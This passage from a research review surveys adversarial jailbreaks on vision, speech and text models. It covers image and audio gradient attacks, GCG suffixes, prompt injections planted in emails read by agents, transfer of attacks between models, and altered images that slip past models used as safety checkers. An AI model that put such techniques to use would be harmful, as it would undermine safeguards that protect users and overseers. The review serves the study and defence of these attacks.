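After their text attacks on Vicuna mostly failed, Carlini and colleagues optimized an image instead of 30 tokens. They kept the same kind of target, a short toxic phrase, and the same source of conversations. They attacked four vision-language models, which take an image and a text prompt as input. In most of them, one network turns the image into vectors, and a second converts these into vectors of the same size as token embeddings. The language model then processes them alongside the text. Every step is differentiable, so PGD can use the gradient of the toxic phrase's probability with respect to each pixel.

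The attack started from random pixels and had practically no limit on how far it could change them. It succeeded every time.

| Model | Attack success rate | Mean distance from the starting image |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 100% | 0.86 |
| Mini GPT-4 (instruction-tuned) | 100% | 2.51 |
| Mini GPT-4 (also trained on human ratings) | 100% | 2.71 |
| LLaMA Adapter | 100% | 3.91 |

These Euclidean distances are small. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the image has 224 by 224 pixels, a distance of 0.86 changes a typical value by about half a brightness level, and 3.91 by 2.6 levels. The usual budget of eight levels would allow a distance of up to 12.2. Carlini and colleagues call LLaVA ten times more vulnerable than the others, but the distances differ only by a factor of 3 to 4.5.

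The adversarial images also affected the model's output beyond the target phrase. When asked for a vile letter to a neighbour, Mini GPT-4 wrote a polite complaint if shown ordinary noise and a page of abuse if shown an adversarial image.

Mini GPT-4 is the closest comparison with text, because it feeds its images to a frozen Vicuna. The best text attack on Vicuna had succeeded 8% of the time. But the two attacks differ in more than discreteness. Thirty tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 give an attacker about 450 bits of choice, while an image with no limit on its pixels gives 1.2 million. The image also enters the language model as continuous vectors, so the attack is a soft-prompt attack restricted to the vectors that the image network can produce.

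The text searches were also weak, and GCG soon broke Vicuna with text. Much of the gap between 8% and 100% therefore came from the search algorithms. The attack's position also matters. On LLaMA, which had no safety training, the same text attack succeeded 61% of the time when its tokens came after the user's question and 2% when they came before it.

Image attackers also need less computation. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) describes attacks that optimize an image through the vision encoder alone, without running the language model. The encoder holds 1.6% to 18% of the parameters in the models the paper compares, and 0.9% in a 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen. A text attacker has no comparably small component to target and has to run the whole language model for each candidate text.

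### Images that become discrete tokens

Some models turn images into discrete tokens before the language model reads them. Rando, Korevaar and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient-based Jailbreak Images for Multimodal Fusion Models*, attacked one of these, Meta's Chameleon. Its image network produces 1,024 vectors $z_i$ of 256 numbers each. The tokenizer replaces each vector with the nearest entry $c_k$ in a fixed list called a codebook:

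$$q_i = \arg\min_k \|z_i - c_k\|$$

A small change to the pixels moves $z_i$ slightly but usually leaves $q_i$ the same. The gradient through this step is therefore zero almost everywhere, so PGD cannot use it to update the pixels.

Rando and colleagues replaced the step with a small neural network trained to imitate it, which they call a tokenizer shortcut. They built two versions. The embedding shortcut maps each $z_i$ directly to a vector that resembles the right token's embedding. The one-hot shortcut gives each of 16,384 tokens a probability $\pi_w(z_i)$ and passes on the weighted average of their embeddings:

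$$\tilde v_i = \sum_w \pi_w(z_i)\, E(w)$$

This is the same kind of blend that GBDA uses for words. If one token gets nearly all the probability, the gradient for the others vanishes, so the researchers flattened the probabilities with a temperature setting. The attack's success rate was 12.9% at a temperature of 1, 71.3% at 6 and 25.6% at 10.

They optimized a separate image for each of 80 harmful requests and compared the results with GCG, which had 20 text tokens per request.

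| Attack on Chameleon-7B | With the shortcut | With the real tokenizer |
|---|---|---|
| Image, one-hot shortcut | 71.3% | 47.5% |
| Image, embedding shortcut | 70.0% | 0.0% |
| GCG, text | not needed | 63.8% |

The paper's main comparison uses the column with the shortcut, where the image attacks succeeded on 57 and 56 of 80 requests and GCG succeeded on 51. This difference could easily be due to chance. GCG also ran for only 200 steps, while the image attacks ran for 500.

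More importantly, no one would deploy a model with the shortcut. With the real tokenizer, the better image attack worked on 38 requests, fewer than the text attack. The attack through the embedding shortcut failed completely, presumably because it relied on vectors between the codebook entries, and the tokenizer's rounding removes them. The one-hot shortcut always passes on a blend of real token embeddings, and the attack through it kept more of its effect. Soft prompts lose their effect in the same way when an attacker rounds them to text.

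Rando and colleagues also estimate that the image attack needs a third of the computation of GCG, the text attack. Both took about 100 steps to succeed. Each image step runs the model forward and backward once over 1,024 image tokens, totaling 102,400 token operations in each direction over 100 steps. Each GCG step tests 512 candidates of 20 tokens, totaling about a million forward operations over 100 steps, and makes one backward pass. The paper gives GCG's backward total as 20,000, but 100 steps on 20 tokens make 2,000.

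The error hardly affects the result. If a backward operation takes three times as much compute as a forward one, as the paper assumes, the correct totals equal 1.03 million forward operations for GCG and 410,000 for images. The ratio is 2.5, compared with 2.65 from the printed totals. Under the more common assumption that a backward operation takes twice as much compute, the ratio is 3.3.

However, these counts leave out the request and the target response, which the model must also process for every candidate. If they add 50 tokens, GCG needs about eight times as much computation as the image attack. Whether or not they are counted, the image attacker optimizes 51 times as many tokens as GCG does, using less computation.

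Results from a defence called Circuit Breakers hint that text and image attacks work through similar activations. The defence retrains a model to disrupt the activations behind harmful output. Although this training used only text, the two image attacks succeeded just 0.0% and 3.8% of the time against the defended model, compared with 10.0% for the text attack GCG. However, the defended model often produced gibberish, so some of this protection came from damage to the model.

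Chameleon's real tokenizer weakened the image attack, but other discrete tokenizers give hardly any protection. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Discrete Image Tokenizers* (Bhagwatkar, Rish and colleagues, 2026) ran the real tokenizer in every forward pass. On the backward pass it used a straight-through estimator, which treats the rounding step as if it had left its input unchanged. The resulting gradient is inexact but usually points in a useful direction.

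Changing each pixel value by at most two brightness levels cut the average accuracy of a classifier built on the tokenizer UniTok from 84.1% to 0%. A language model that uses the same tokenizer answered 66.9% of questions about ordinary images correctly, but only 10.0% under attack. After Bhagwatkar and colleagues retrained only the tokenizer's encoder on adversarial images, the language model's accuracy rose to 47.1% under attack but fell to 59.1% on ordinary images. Much of the weakness was therefore in the step that converts pixels to tokens.

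The goals differ from those in the Chameleon experiment, and making a model answer a question wrongly is easier than making it comply with a request it was trained to refuse. Still, the tokenizer results show that discrete tokens inside a model don't stop an attacker who controls continuous pixels. The attacker only needs an approximate gradient, and can then test each change by running it through the real tokenizer.

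Changing an image's tokens isn't enough for an attack to succeed either. On two other models in the study, even failed attacks changed about 125 of an image's 128 tokens. Presumably many codebook entries are near-synonyms, so an attack can replace almost all of an image's tokens without much changing what the image means to the model.

### Control measured in bits

*Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations* (Fort, 2023) compares attacks on text tokens with attacks on the vectors that a language model computes from them. The continuous attack adds an optimized change of any size to the vectors at the first $a$ positions of a random text, just after the embedding lookup. The attack succeeds only if the model's next $t$ tokens all match a target sequence drawn at random from the vocabulary. Fort increased $t$ until the attack succeeded only half the time, and called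 that length $t_{\max}$.

It grew in proportion to the number of vectors under the attacker's control:

$$t_{\max} = \kappa\, a$$

The constant $\kappa$, the attack multiplier, is the number of output tokens that one vector can control. It was 24.2 for Pythia-70M, the smallest model tested from an open family, and 128.4 for Pythia-1.4B. In Pythia-70M, the attack was just as strong with up to 100 other tokens between it and the output. With 2,000 tokens in between, one vector could still control about eight output tokens.

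To compare models and channels, Fort converted both sides into bits. A vector of $d$ numbers, each stored with $p$ bits, gives the attacker $dp$ bits, so $a$ vectors give $adp$. An output of $t_{\max}$ tokens from a vocabulary of $V$ contains $t_{\max} \log_2 V$ bits. If each output bit requires $\chi$ input bits, then

$$a\,d\,p = \chi\, t_{\max} \log_2 V.$$

Dividing by $a$ and replacing $t_{\max}/a$ with $\kappa$ gives

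$$\chi = \frac{dp}{\kappa \log_2 V}.$$

Fort calls $\chi$ the attack resistance. Each vector in Pythia-70M has 512 numbers of 16 bits each, or 8,192 bits in total. A token from the model's vocabulary of about 50,000 carries 15.6 bits, so the 24.2 tokens that one vector controls carry 378 bits. The attack resistance is $8{,}192/378 \approx 21.7$.

The text attack replaced the first $a$ tokens instead. For each position in turn, it tried every token in the vocabulary and kept the best. It had to replace about eight tokens to force one output token, while the continuous attack needed to control only about 1/24 of a token's vector. The continuous attack was therefore about 200 times as strong per position. Because the text attack's input and output are both tokens, the vocabulary size cancels out of the formula, and the attack resistance is the number of input tokens replaced per output token,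 8.3.

An attacker who controls a vector controls 525 times as many bits as one who controls a token, but gets only about 200 times as much output. Per bit, text is therefore about 2.6 times as efficient. Fort suggests that this is because the model was trained on tokens, while most vectors resemble nothing in its training.

The paper's introduction describes the two attacks as within a factor of two of each other, but its table gives a ratio of 2.6. The ratio depends on how one averages the text results. Targets of one, two and four tokens gave multipliers of 0.085, 0.120 and 0.120. The paper's average of 0.12 puts most weight on the least certain estimates. The usual weighting, which favors the more certain estimates, would give an average of about 0.1 and a ratio close to two.

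The assumption about precision matters much more. The formula counts all 16 bits of each number, but the less significant ones may not affect the model's output, as Fort acknowledges. Vectors and tokens are about equally efficient per bit if only six bits affect the output, and vectors are twice as efficient if only three do. The comparison also relies on one very small model and a text search that never revisits a position.

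A better search can make text attacks look much more efficient. In the *Claudini* experiments, GPT-5.5's search needed 1.5 input tokens per output token instead of eight and succeeded with a probability of about 67%. However, the model under attack was far larger, and the search started from the target itself. The minimum is about one input token per output token, because short prompts can't produce most longer outputs.

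Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, provide an independent check on the results for continuous inputs. To compress text, they optimized a single input vector until a frozen model could reproduce a whole passage from it. Their test is nearly the same as Fort's, except that it uses random words instead of random tokens and allows 1% errors. The last column of the table shows the result of applying the attack-resistance formula to their counts.

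| Model | Tokens per vector, Fort | Attack resistance, Fort | Tokens per vector, Kuratov and colleagues | Attack resistance from these counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 36 | 21.7 | 65 | 12.1 |
| Pythia-410M | 70 | 15.0 | 72 | 14.6 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 128 | 16.3 | 139 | 15.1 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | | | 316 | 6.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | | | 792 | 4.9 |

The two groups' results agree well on the larger Pythia models. Both also found that Pythia-2.8B holds less than Pythia-1.4B, even though its vectors are longer. Kuratov and colleagues confirmed that capacity grows almost in proportion to the number of vectors. How much text fit depended on how unpredictable the passage was, not on its length. Llama-3.1-8B could store 1,568 tokens of ordinary prose in one vector, but only 792 tokens of random words. This supports measuring the output in bits.

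However, the attack resistance varies between language models. Fort found 49.0 for Phi-1 and 26.8 for Phi-1.5, two Microsoft models of the same size. The Llama models have values of five or six, so an attacker gets about three times as much output from each input bit as in most of the Pythia models. Differences in training probably explain some of this variation.

The law also applies only to exact control over arbitrary text. Whether a model complies with a request is a single yes-or-no decision. If the formula applied to that decision, an attacker would need only about eight bits, or half a token. Real models can resist far longer suffixes because safety training works against the attacker. Fort's experiments don't test against such training, since a model would not normally produce a random string but has not been trained to refuse to produce one.

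### Speech models

In *On Optimizing Multimodal Jailbreaks for Spoken Language Models*, Krishnan, Stańczak and Klakow (2026) attacked four open models that accept both text and sound. They used GCG on a text suffix and PGD on an audio clip, with 1,000 steps each. In both cases, they optimized one attack on eight harmful requests and tested it on 480 others. The requests were always text, and the clip was music or speech.

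Attacks through audio alone were consistently weaker than attacks through text alone. A 16-token text suffix succeeded on 90.9% of requests to Qwen2 Audio and 59% to Qwen2.5 Omni, but even a 64-token suffix succeeded on only 3.0% to Gemma 3N. The text search was also a weak version of GCG, testing 32 candidates per step instead of the usual 512.

The audio attack did not outperform the text attack, so continuous inputs are not always easier to attack, even when they give the attacker far more bits to work with. The longest clips lasted eight seconds, or 128,000 values at the usual rate of 16,000 per second. The budget allowed each value to change by up to 0.001 on a scale from −1 to 1, which leaves 65 possible settings if the clip is stored with 16 bits per value. An eight-second clip therefore gives the attacker about 770,000 bits, compared with roughly 275 for 16 tokens from Qwen's vocabulary.

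The size of each change probably matters more here than the number of bits. A budget of 0.001 barely changes what a listener hears, while the suffix could be any text. Krishnan and colleagues suggest that the speech encoder dampens small changes before they reach the language model. They didn't test larger budgets, so the result doesn't show that audio is inherently weaker.

Results with a looser limit fit this explanation. *Improving Generalizability and Undetectability for Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Pre-trained Models* (2025) allowed audio changes of 0.01, ten times as much, in attacks on models that match sounds and images to text. Audio attacks were about as effective as image attacks, and text attacks were noticeably weaker. The paper attributes this to the continuous signal, but its experiments don't separate the effect of continuity from that of the attacker's amount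 of control. The tasks were classification and retrieval, so the attacks also didn't have to overcome safety training.

In tests by Krishnan and colleagues, optimizing text and audio together was 1.5 to 20 times as effective as optimizing either alone. The combined attack succeeded even against Gemma 3N when it paired a text suffix with longer audio clips. In Qwen2.5 Omni, the text-only and audio-only attacks pushed the last layer's activations into clearly separate regions, and the combined attack pushed them into a third region. Audio can apparently change the model's activations in ways that text doesn't, so robustness to each channel separately doesn't imply robustness to both at once.

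Some models convert sound into discrete tokens, which can leave the attacker without a usable gradient. For such models, *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (2026) estimates the gradient by sampling. *Audio Jailbreak Attacks* (2025) attacks SpeechGPT by searching greedily over the tokens, much as one would with text, and then converting the result back into sound.

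Models also differ in how much weight they give each input channel, even when the attack is not optimized. *A Systematic Study of Cross-Modal Typographic Attacks on Audio-Visual Reasoning* (2026) gave models misleading content as a text prompt, as speech or as writing inside a video. On questions about what a video shows, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B followed the misleading text prompt 58.69% of the time, the writing in the video 50.34% and the speech 24.27%. On another benchmark, text prompts worked best against Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, while writing in the video worked best against Gemini 3.7 Flash. A model may resist an audio attack simply because it gives speech little weight, whether or not the signal is continuous.

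### Discreteness or amount of control

Two experiments come close to changing only one of these factors. Fort varied the amount of control within a continuous attack by letting the attacker change only a random fraction of each vector's numbers. The number of output tokens fell in proportion, so half a vector dictated about half as many. Spreading one attack over several texts at once had the same effect. With $f$ for the fraction and $n$ for the number of texts, the law becomes

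$$t_{\max} = \kappa\, \frac{f a}{n}.$$

The amount of control therefore affects an attack's power even when every input is continuous.

A speech experiment isolates the effect of discreteness almost as well. In *Speech Tokenizers are Vulnerable*, Zhang, Mi and colleagues (2026) fed a small language model either the continuous vectors that the StableToken tokenizer produces before rounding or the discrete tokens it produces after. The model had to recognize spoken commands, and the attack made small changes to the sound wave. The attack lowered the score from 96.7 to 35.0 with the continuous vectors and from 91.0 to 27.9 with the discrete tokens, so the discrete version was no more robust.

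Rounding can protect a model only if changes stay small enough to round away, and the attack's changes did not. On another tokenizer, the attack changed 99.88% of the tokens, while random noise of the same energy changed 56.12%. The attack also worsened answers to questions about audio from large models that weren't used to optimize it. Average quality scores, assigned by another language model, fell from 7.73 to 5.23 for Qwen3-Omni and from 7.81 to 5.89 for Gemini 3 Flash.

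The StableToken result applies to tokens computed from a continuous signal, which an attacker can push until it crosses into another token's region. An attacker who types text has no underlying signal to push, so discreteness makes the search harder. In the Chameleon comparison, GCG used at least 2.5 times as much computation as the image attacks to optimize about a fiftieth as many tokens. But its text attack did better than the image attacks once the real tokenizer was back in place.

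Discreteness thus seems to affect mainly how hard it is to find an attack, while the attacker's amount of control over the input affects what the attack can achieve. But counting the bits an attacker controls is a poor way to compare control across channels. In the speech experiments, the audio attacker had about 2,800 times as many bits as the text attacker and still did worse. A single token can reverse the meaning of a request, while thousands of barely audible changes may cancel out or be lost in the encoder.

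Even within one channel, an attacker may not need much of the control they nominally have. *Sparse Tokens Suffice* (2026) measures how the gradient of an audio attack spreads over the roughly 60 audio tokens of a typical clip in Qwen3-Omni, and argues that attacking a small subset of them is enough.

Chameleon would allow a cleaner test than any of these, because its text and images both enter as discrete tokens. Rando and colleagues gave the text attacker only 20 tokens, but a new experiment could compare an attack on 1,024 text tokens with an attack on the 1,024 tokens of an image, with the real tokenizer in place and the same amount of computation for each. If text still did as well or better, the large number of inputs would explain most of the advantage that images had in 2023.

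## Experiments on transfer between models

Most of the attacks described so far need the target's weights, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't release for their leading models. An attacker can instead optimize an attack against an open model and try it on the target. Such attacks often transfer between image classifiers. But a large test in 2024 found almost no transfer between vision-language models, even though gradient descent on pixels easily breaks the models it is run against.

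### Text suffixes

In 2023, Zou and colleagues optimized their GCG suffixes on open models, mainly two sizes of Vicuna, and then tried them on commercial chatbots. Success rates were up to 84% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, 66% on PaLM-2 and 2.1% on Claude. The rates on the GPT models may be high partly because Vicuna, which was trained on ChatGPT's outputs, resembles them.

Later attempts had less success. Meade, Patel and Reddy (2025), in *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models*, tested suffixes across 13 open models and found that they transferred poorly and inconsistently. Transfer depended heavily on the target's safety training. Suffixes often transferred to models that had learned to refuse by fine-tuning, such as Koala-7B and Saferpaca-7B. They almost never transferred to Llama2-7B-Chat and Starling-7B-β, which were trained on preferences between answers, even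 from the best of 21 sets of source models. But suffixes optimized directly on those two models mostly failed as well, so a failed transfer may mean only that the target is hard to break, not that it has little in common with the source.

The same problem affects a result in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, where suffixes optimized on Llama 3.2 transferred better to Qwen than suffixes optimized on Qwen did to Llama 3.2. Attacks optimized on Llama 3.2, the safer model, may be more general, or Qwen may be easier to attack.

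Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, tested newer models. They planted commands in emails and other material that a software agent reads, and used GCG to optimize 15 tokens on each side of the command. An attack succeeded only if the agent carried out the command, for example by sending an email. They optimized the injections on Qwen3-4B, then tried those that had worked there at least once on seven other models. Some injections were optimized for a single task and others for many tasks at once.

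| Model | Single-task injections | Universal injections |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (attacked) | 61.3% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 24.7% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.4% | 29.6% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 21.7% | 22.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9% | 7.7% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | under 2% | under 2% |

Some of the success within the Qwen family may come from the command itself, which stays in plain text. Without any optimized tokens, the command alone worked on Qwen3-4B about 20% to 25% of the time in two of the four test environments and almost never in the others. The low rates on GPT-5 are hard to interpret because GPT-5 resists other attacks too. A search that could query GPT-5 directly and used another copy of GPT-5 to write the injections succeeded less than 5% of the time.

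### Image jailbreaks

A jailbreak is an input that makes a model answer requests that its developers trained it to refuse. In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) attacked and tested more than 40 open models. Most came from Prismatic, a suite that combines different vision networks, language models and training data, so two models can share one part and differ in another. Each attack optimized a single image to make a model comply with many harmful requests. Another language model, Claude 3 Opus, scored how harmful and helpful the answers were.

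The adversarial images always broke the model they were optimized on, in fewer than 500 gradient steps. None broke any other model, even one with the same vision network or language model. An image optimized against eight models at once broke all eight, but no model outside that group.

Attacks transferred only between near-copies of a model. When two models started from identical weights and one was trained on additional data, an image optimized on one model raised the other's score from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with 87.5% on the model it was optimized on. When the target was the same model after two more passes through its training data, the score was about 40%, barely above the 30% without an attack. An image optimized against eight near-copies of a target worked almost as well on the target as a direct attack.

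One near-copy resisted even that. It differed from the others in that its training began with a stage that adjusted only the projector, the small network that converts image vectors for the language model. The others trained the projector and the language model together from the start. This suggests that the projector is the reason images fail to transfer.

Schaeffer and colleagues also suggest that the attacker has too much freedom. Their images have about $10^{1{,}900{,}000}$ possible settings, compared with about $10^{100}$ for a GCG suffix. Breaking eight models at once took no more steps than breaking one, so eight models hardly constrain the image. A search with that much freedom can exploit quirks specific to the models it runs on.

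Something similar may happen with text. In *AnchorRep* (2026), GCG suffixes with a final loss of 1.5 or more, which had failed by the measure used in the search, worked on 71.3% of other requests. Suffixes with low losses did worse, and the suffix that worked on the most requests (93.1%) had a loss of 2.04. This fits the idea that a more thorough search overfits, but the comparison covers only 15 suffixes and concerns transfer between requests, not models.

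But attacks on ImageNet classifiers do transfer, even though the attacker chooses among about $10^{185{,}000}$ images, which is also far more than the number of suffixes. The attacker's freedom of choice therefore can't fully explain why other attacks fail to transfer.

### Two networks that compute the same function

Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) argue in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* that whether an attack transfers between models depends on where it acts. They predict that data-space attacks, which change the input that all models share, can transfer. Representation-space attacks change vectors inside one model, so they predict that these can transfer only if the models' internal vectors are aligned.

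Their simplest case has two networks. The first turns an input $x$ into a vector $\phi(x)$ of $H$ numbers and computes a score with weights $w$:

$$f(x) = w \cdot \phi(x)$$

The second uses the same vector and weights, but rotates both by a matrix $Q$:

$$\tilde\phi(x) = Q^{-1}\phi(x), \qquad \tilde w = Q^\top w$$

The rotations cancel, since $\tilde w \cdot \tilde\phi(x) = w^\top Q\,Q^{-1}\phi(x) = f(x)$. Any change to $x$ therefore affects both scores equally.

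Suppose an attacker adds the same $\delta$ to each network's internal vector. The first network's score changes by $w \cdot \delta$ and the second's by $\tilde w \cdot \delta = w \cdot Q\delta$. For example, suppose the internal vector has two numbers and the first network uses only the first number as its score. If the second network stores the same numbers in reverse order, its score is the second number. Raising the first number then changes the first network's score but not the second's.

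For a given length, the most damaging $\delta$ points along $w$. The share of the damage that carries over to the second network is the transfer ratio:

$$R = \frac{w \cdot Qw}{\|w\|^2}$$

This is the cosine of the angle between $w$ and $Qw$. If $Q$ is random, $Qw$ points in a random direction, and $R$ is distributed like one coordinate of a random vector of length one. The squares of the $H$ coordinates add up to one, so each has an average of $1/H$, and $R$ has a typical size of about $1/\sqrt{H}$. Its average absolute value is slightly smaller:

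$$\mathbb{E}\,|R| \approx \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi H}}$$

For 4,096 dimensions, that is about 0.012. An attack keeps roughly 1.2% of its effect, and half of the time it pushes the score in the wrong direction. To do the original damage, the attacker would typically need a change about 80 times as long, and would still have to be lucky with the direction. The chance that even a tenth of the effect survives is at most

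$$2e^{-(H-1)\cdot 0.1^2/2} \approx 2.6 \times 10^{-9}.$$

The size of the harm falls only with the square root of the number of dimensions in Gupta and colleagues' formula, although they describe it as falling exponentially. The probability of strong transfer does fall exponentially.

The argument shows that representation-space attacks can fail to transfer even between networks that always give the same answers. It does much less to explain why data-space attacks transfer, because two networks that compute the same function fail on the same inputs by definition. Separately trained networks mostly agree on ordinary inputs, but they needn't agree on adversarial ones. Image classifiers often do, and the relabelling experiment by Ilyas and colleagues suggests this is because networks trained on similar photographs learn many of the same non-robust features.

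### Tests of the explanation

Gupta and colleagues trained ten ResNet18 image classifiers on CIFAR-10, varying only the random seed. They then searched for one perturbation that would move 20 images from one class to another, adding it either to the pixels or to the activations at one of four layers. Pixel attacks worked about as well on other networks as on the attacked ones, or slightly less well. Activation attacks mostly failed on other networks, with some transfer at the first layer, where the networks had perhaps diverged least.

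The pixel budgets ranged from 0.25 to 1.0. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the smallest budget is about eight times the usual 8/255, and the largest lets the attacker replace the whole image. An image that actually shows the target class would fool every network, so the activation results are more informative than the pixel results.

The experiments on language models used soft prompts as the representation-space attack. In these experiments, 80 vectors were optimized against one of eight models and then fed to others with embeddings of the same length. The soft prompts almost never worked on another model. Their success on the model they were optimized against varied a lot between random seeds, which weakens the result somewhat. But even the soft prompts that worked well on that model seldom transferred.

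The researchers then looked for transfer where the theory allows it. They fine-tuned a three-billion-parameter Llama model on three datasets and saved versions along the way, which gave them 13 closely related models. Soft prompts transferred consistently between these models, often with no loss of strength. The average cosine similarity between two models' activations on the same text was above 0.9 for the related models and below 0.05 for independently developed ones.

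They also report a second measure of similarity, centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compares how two models arrange the same set of inputs relative to one another. It was above 0.99 for the relatives, but some pairs of independent models also reached 0.99. This is less surprising given that the linear version of CKA ignores rotations, as Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *One Attack to Fool Them All*. Cosine similarity is the better measure for this purpose, because linear CKA would give the two networks in the proof a perfect score even though attacks on their internal vectors don't transfer.

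In the last test, Gupta and colleagues returned to vision-language models, using 16 from the Prismatic suite. They optimized text suffixes on two models at a time and tried the suffixes on the other 14, with no image. Success ranged from 0% to 100% and was higher on models with the same language model as the attacked pair. Sharing a vision network made little difference. So text attacks can transfer within a suite where image attacks had failed to, but not reliably.

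The researchers explain the failed image attacks by treating text as the language model's real input and an image as a disturbance to its activations, even though they count pixels as data for a classifier. Differences between the models' projectors support this explanation, since no two models had similar vectors at the projector's output for the same photographs. When the researchers optimized that output directly instead of the pixels, the attacks transferred, but an attacker who can only upload an image can't do this. The explanation also leaves out models without a separate projector, such as Chameleon, where Rando and colleagues had also found poor transfer.

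### Images that do transfer

In 2026, several groups found images that transfer between models. Cui, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, optimized one image on Qwen2-VL-7B with two changes to the usual method. They constrained the image by randomly moving, rotating and resizing it during the search and by penalizing abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels. They also rewarded any answer with roughly the intended meaning instead of one exact string.

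The attack includes a text instruction as well as the image, so it matters how much the image adds. The table shows success rates on one set of harmful requests.

| Version of the attack | Attacked model | Average of four other models |
|---|---|---|
| Text instruction without the image | 15.9% | 40.8% |
| Image without constraints | 89.8% | 52.0% |
| Constrained image, exact target string | 72.4% | 55.8% |
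| Full method | 81.6% | 71.8% |

Constraining the image lowered the attack's score by eight points on the attacked model and raised it by 20 points on the others. This fits the suggestion that unconstrained images overfit. The constrained images also developed shapes that resemble letters. Cui and colleagues think these shapes transfer because most vision-language models learn to read text in images.

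On small commercial models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the average was only 32%, compared with 20% for the requests alone. Some of that gain may come from the text instruction.

Transferred attacks are much better at changing how a model describes an image than at making it comply with requests it would otherwise refuse. Nie and colleagues perturbed photographs so that a model would describe a different picture. They optimized the perturbations on three versions of the image-caption model CLIP, without querying the commercial models they were targeting. An attempt counted as a success if a language model judged the description similar enough to that of the target picture. With changes of up to 16 brightness levels, the attack succeeded 77.1% of the time on average across ten leading commercial models, including 77.2% on GPT-5.4 and 81.6% on Claude 4.6. At the more usual limit of eight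 levels, the average over six of the models was 47.7%.

More reasoning didn't make the models harder to fool. On GPT-5.5, the attack's success rate rose from 64% without reasoning to 70% with a lot of it. In examples from *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026), recent GPT, Gemini and Claude models all described a perturbed image of a panda as a dog.

These results contradict the simple version of the explanation, in which images behave like representation-space attacks on any vision-language model. Gupta and colleagues had noticed that earlier successes often used meaningful changes or pursued narrower goals than a universal jailbreak. I think the results fit a modified version, in which an attack transfers if it changes something that both models have learned to interpret in the same way. That would include faint letters or the outline of another object, but not a pattern tuned to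 one projector.

Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) give some further support in *Text-Anchored Semantic Perturbations for Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models*. They used CLIP to move an image's meaning closer to that of a harmful request, and report that the jailbreaks transferred to commercial models. They, too, attribute earlier failures to overfitting to details of the source model.

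The studies differ in their goals, methods and target models, so they don't isolate the cause. One could test the effect of the goal by using the same method on the same models to seek both a false description and a universal jailbreak. Companies also don't say how their vision networks work. If many of these networks resemble CLIP, transfer from CLIP would be unsurprising.

### Failures shared by deployed systems

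Having one model check another is less useful when attacks transfer between them. Nie and colleagues asked models to flag unsafe images. GPT-5.5 caught 76.3% of the original images but only 9.1% of the altered ones, and Claude Opus 4.8 caught 65.7% and 1.0%. If the two models' errors on the original images were independent, about 8% of those images would get past both. The attack doesn't depend on the target, so both models presumably judged the same altered images. In that case, at least 89.9% of the altered images got past both.

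For text, the risk of transfer currently seems greatest between models fine-tuned from the same base model. Many deployed systems are fine-tuned versions of the same few open models, and attacks transferred well between such versions, even attacks on internal vectors. Results from Hofer and colleagues suggest that different companies' models share fewer weaknesses to optimized suffixes, though a better search might find suffixes that work on more models. When a company runs thousands of copies of one model, an attack doesn't need to transfer between models, since an input that breaks one copy will usually break the rest.

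Gupta and colleagues warn that this could get worse if models' representations converge as they grow, as some researchers expect. But models could converge on the same arrangement of concepts and still differ by a rotation, which is enough to stop a soft prompt from transferring. Convergence would matter more for attacks through ordinary text and images, because models that interpret inputs the same way are more likely to misinterpret the same ones. As a defence, *AnchorRep* proposes training a model so that its representations differ from those of other models.

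## Human studies of whether adversarial text keeps its meaning

An attack on a review classifier has to leave the review's sentiment unchanged. Since text has no equivalent of the limit on pixel changes used for images, researchers have to ask people what the altered texts mean.

### One changed word

Suppose a classifier correctly labels the review "The plot is never dull" as positive, and an attacker may change one of its five words.

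| Altered review | True sentiment | If the classifier now answers "negative" |
|---|---|---|
| The story is never dull. | Positive | It has made an error |
| The plot is always dull. | Negative | It is right |
| The plot are never dull. | Positive | It has made an error, on a text that looks wrong |

All three versions change the same number of words, so counting changed words can't separate them. Comparing embeddings doesn't reliably separate them either, because opposites such as "never" and "always" occur in similar contexts and can have similar embeddings. Many attacks therefore use embeddings adjusted to push opposites apart. They also use a sentence encoder, a second model that turns a whole text into a vector, and reject a change if the vectors for the original and changed texts differ too much.

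The encoder can also make mistakes. In *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples*, Morris (2020) replaced at least three words per text with their opposites, and similarity models still accepted some of the results. At any threshold, such failures were less than half as common as successful attacks on the classifiers. But when an attack relies on an encoder, a changed answer may be the encoder's error rather than the classifier's. A pixel limit avoids this problem because checking it takes only subtraction.

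### Readers' verdicts on synonym swaps

TextFooler, a widely used attack, ranks the words in a text by their influence on the classifier and replaces them with near-synonyms until the classification changes. In the paper that introduced it, *Is BERT Really Robust?* (2019), two human judges per task rated whether the altered sentences were similar to the originals. Morris, Lifland and colleagues objected to this kind of question in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020), because people tend to call two sentences similar if they share most of their words.

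They instead asked ten crowdworkers per example whether the changes preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). TextFooler's successful attacks averaged 3.28 and those of an older method, GeneticAttack, averaged 2.70, both below the 4 that meant "agree". A grammar checker found more errors in the altered text than in the original for 50% of TextFooler's examples and 32% of GeneticAttack's. When workers saw a shuffled mix of original and altered film-review sentences, they judged 57% of TextFooler's sentences and 19% of the originals to be computer-altered.

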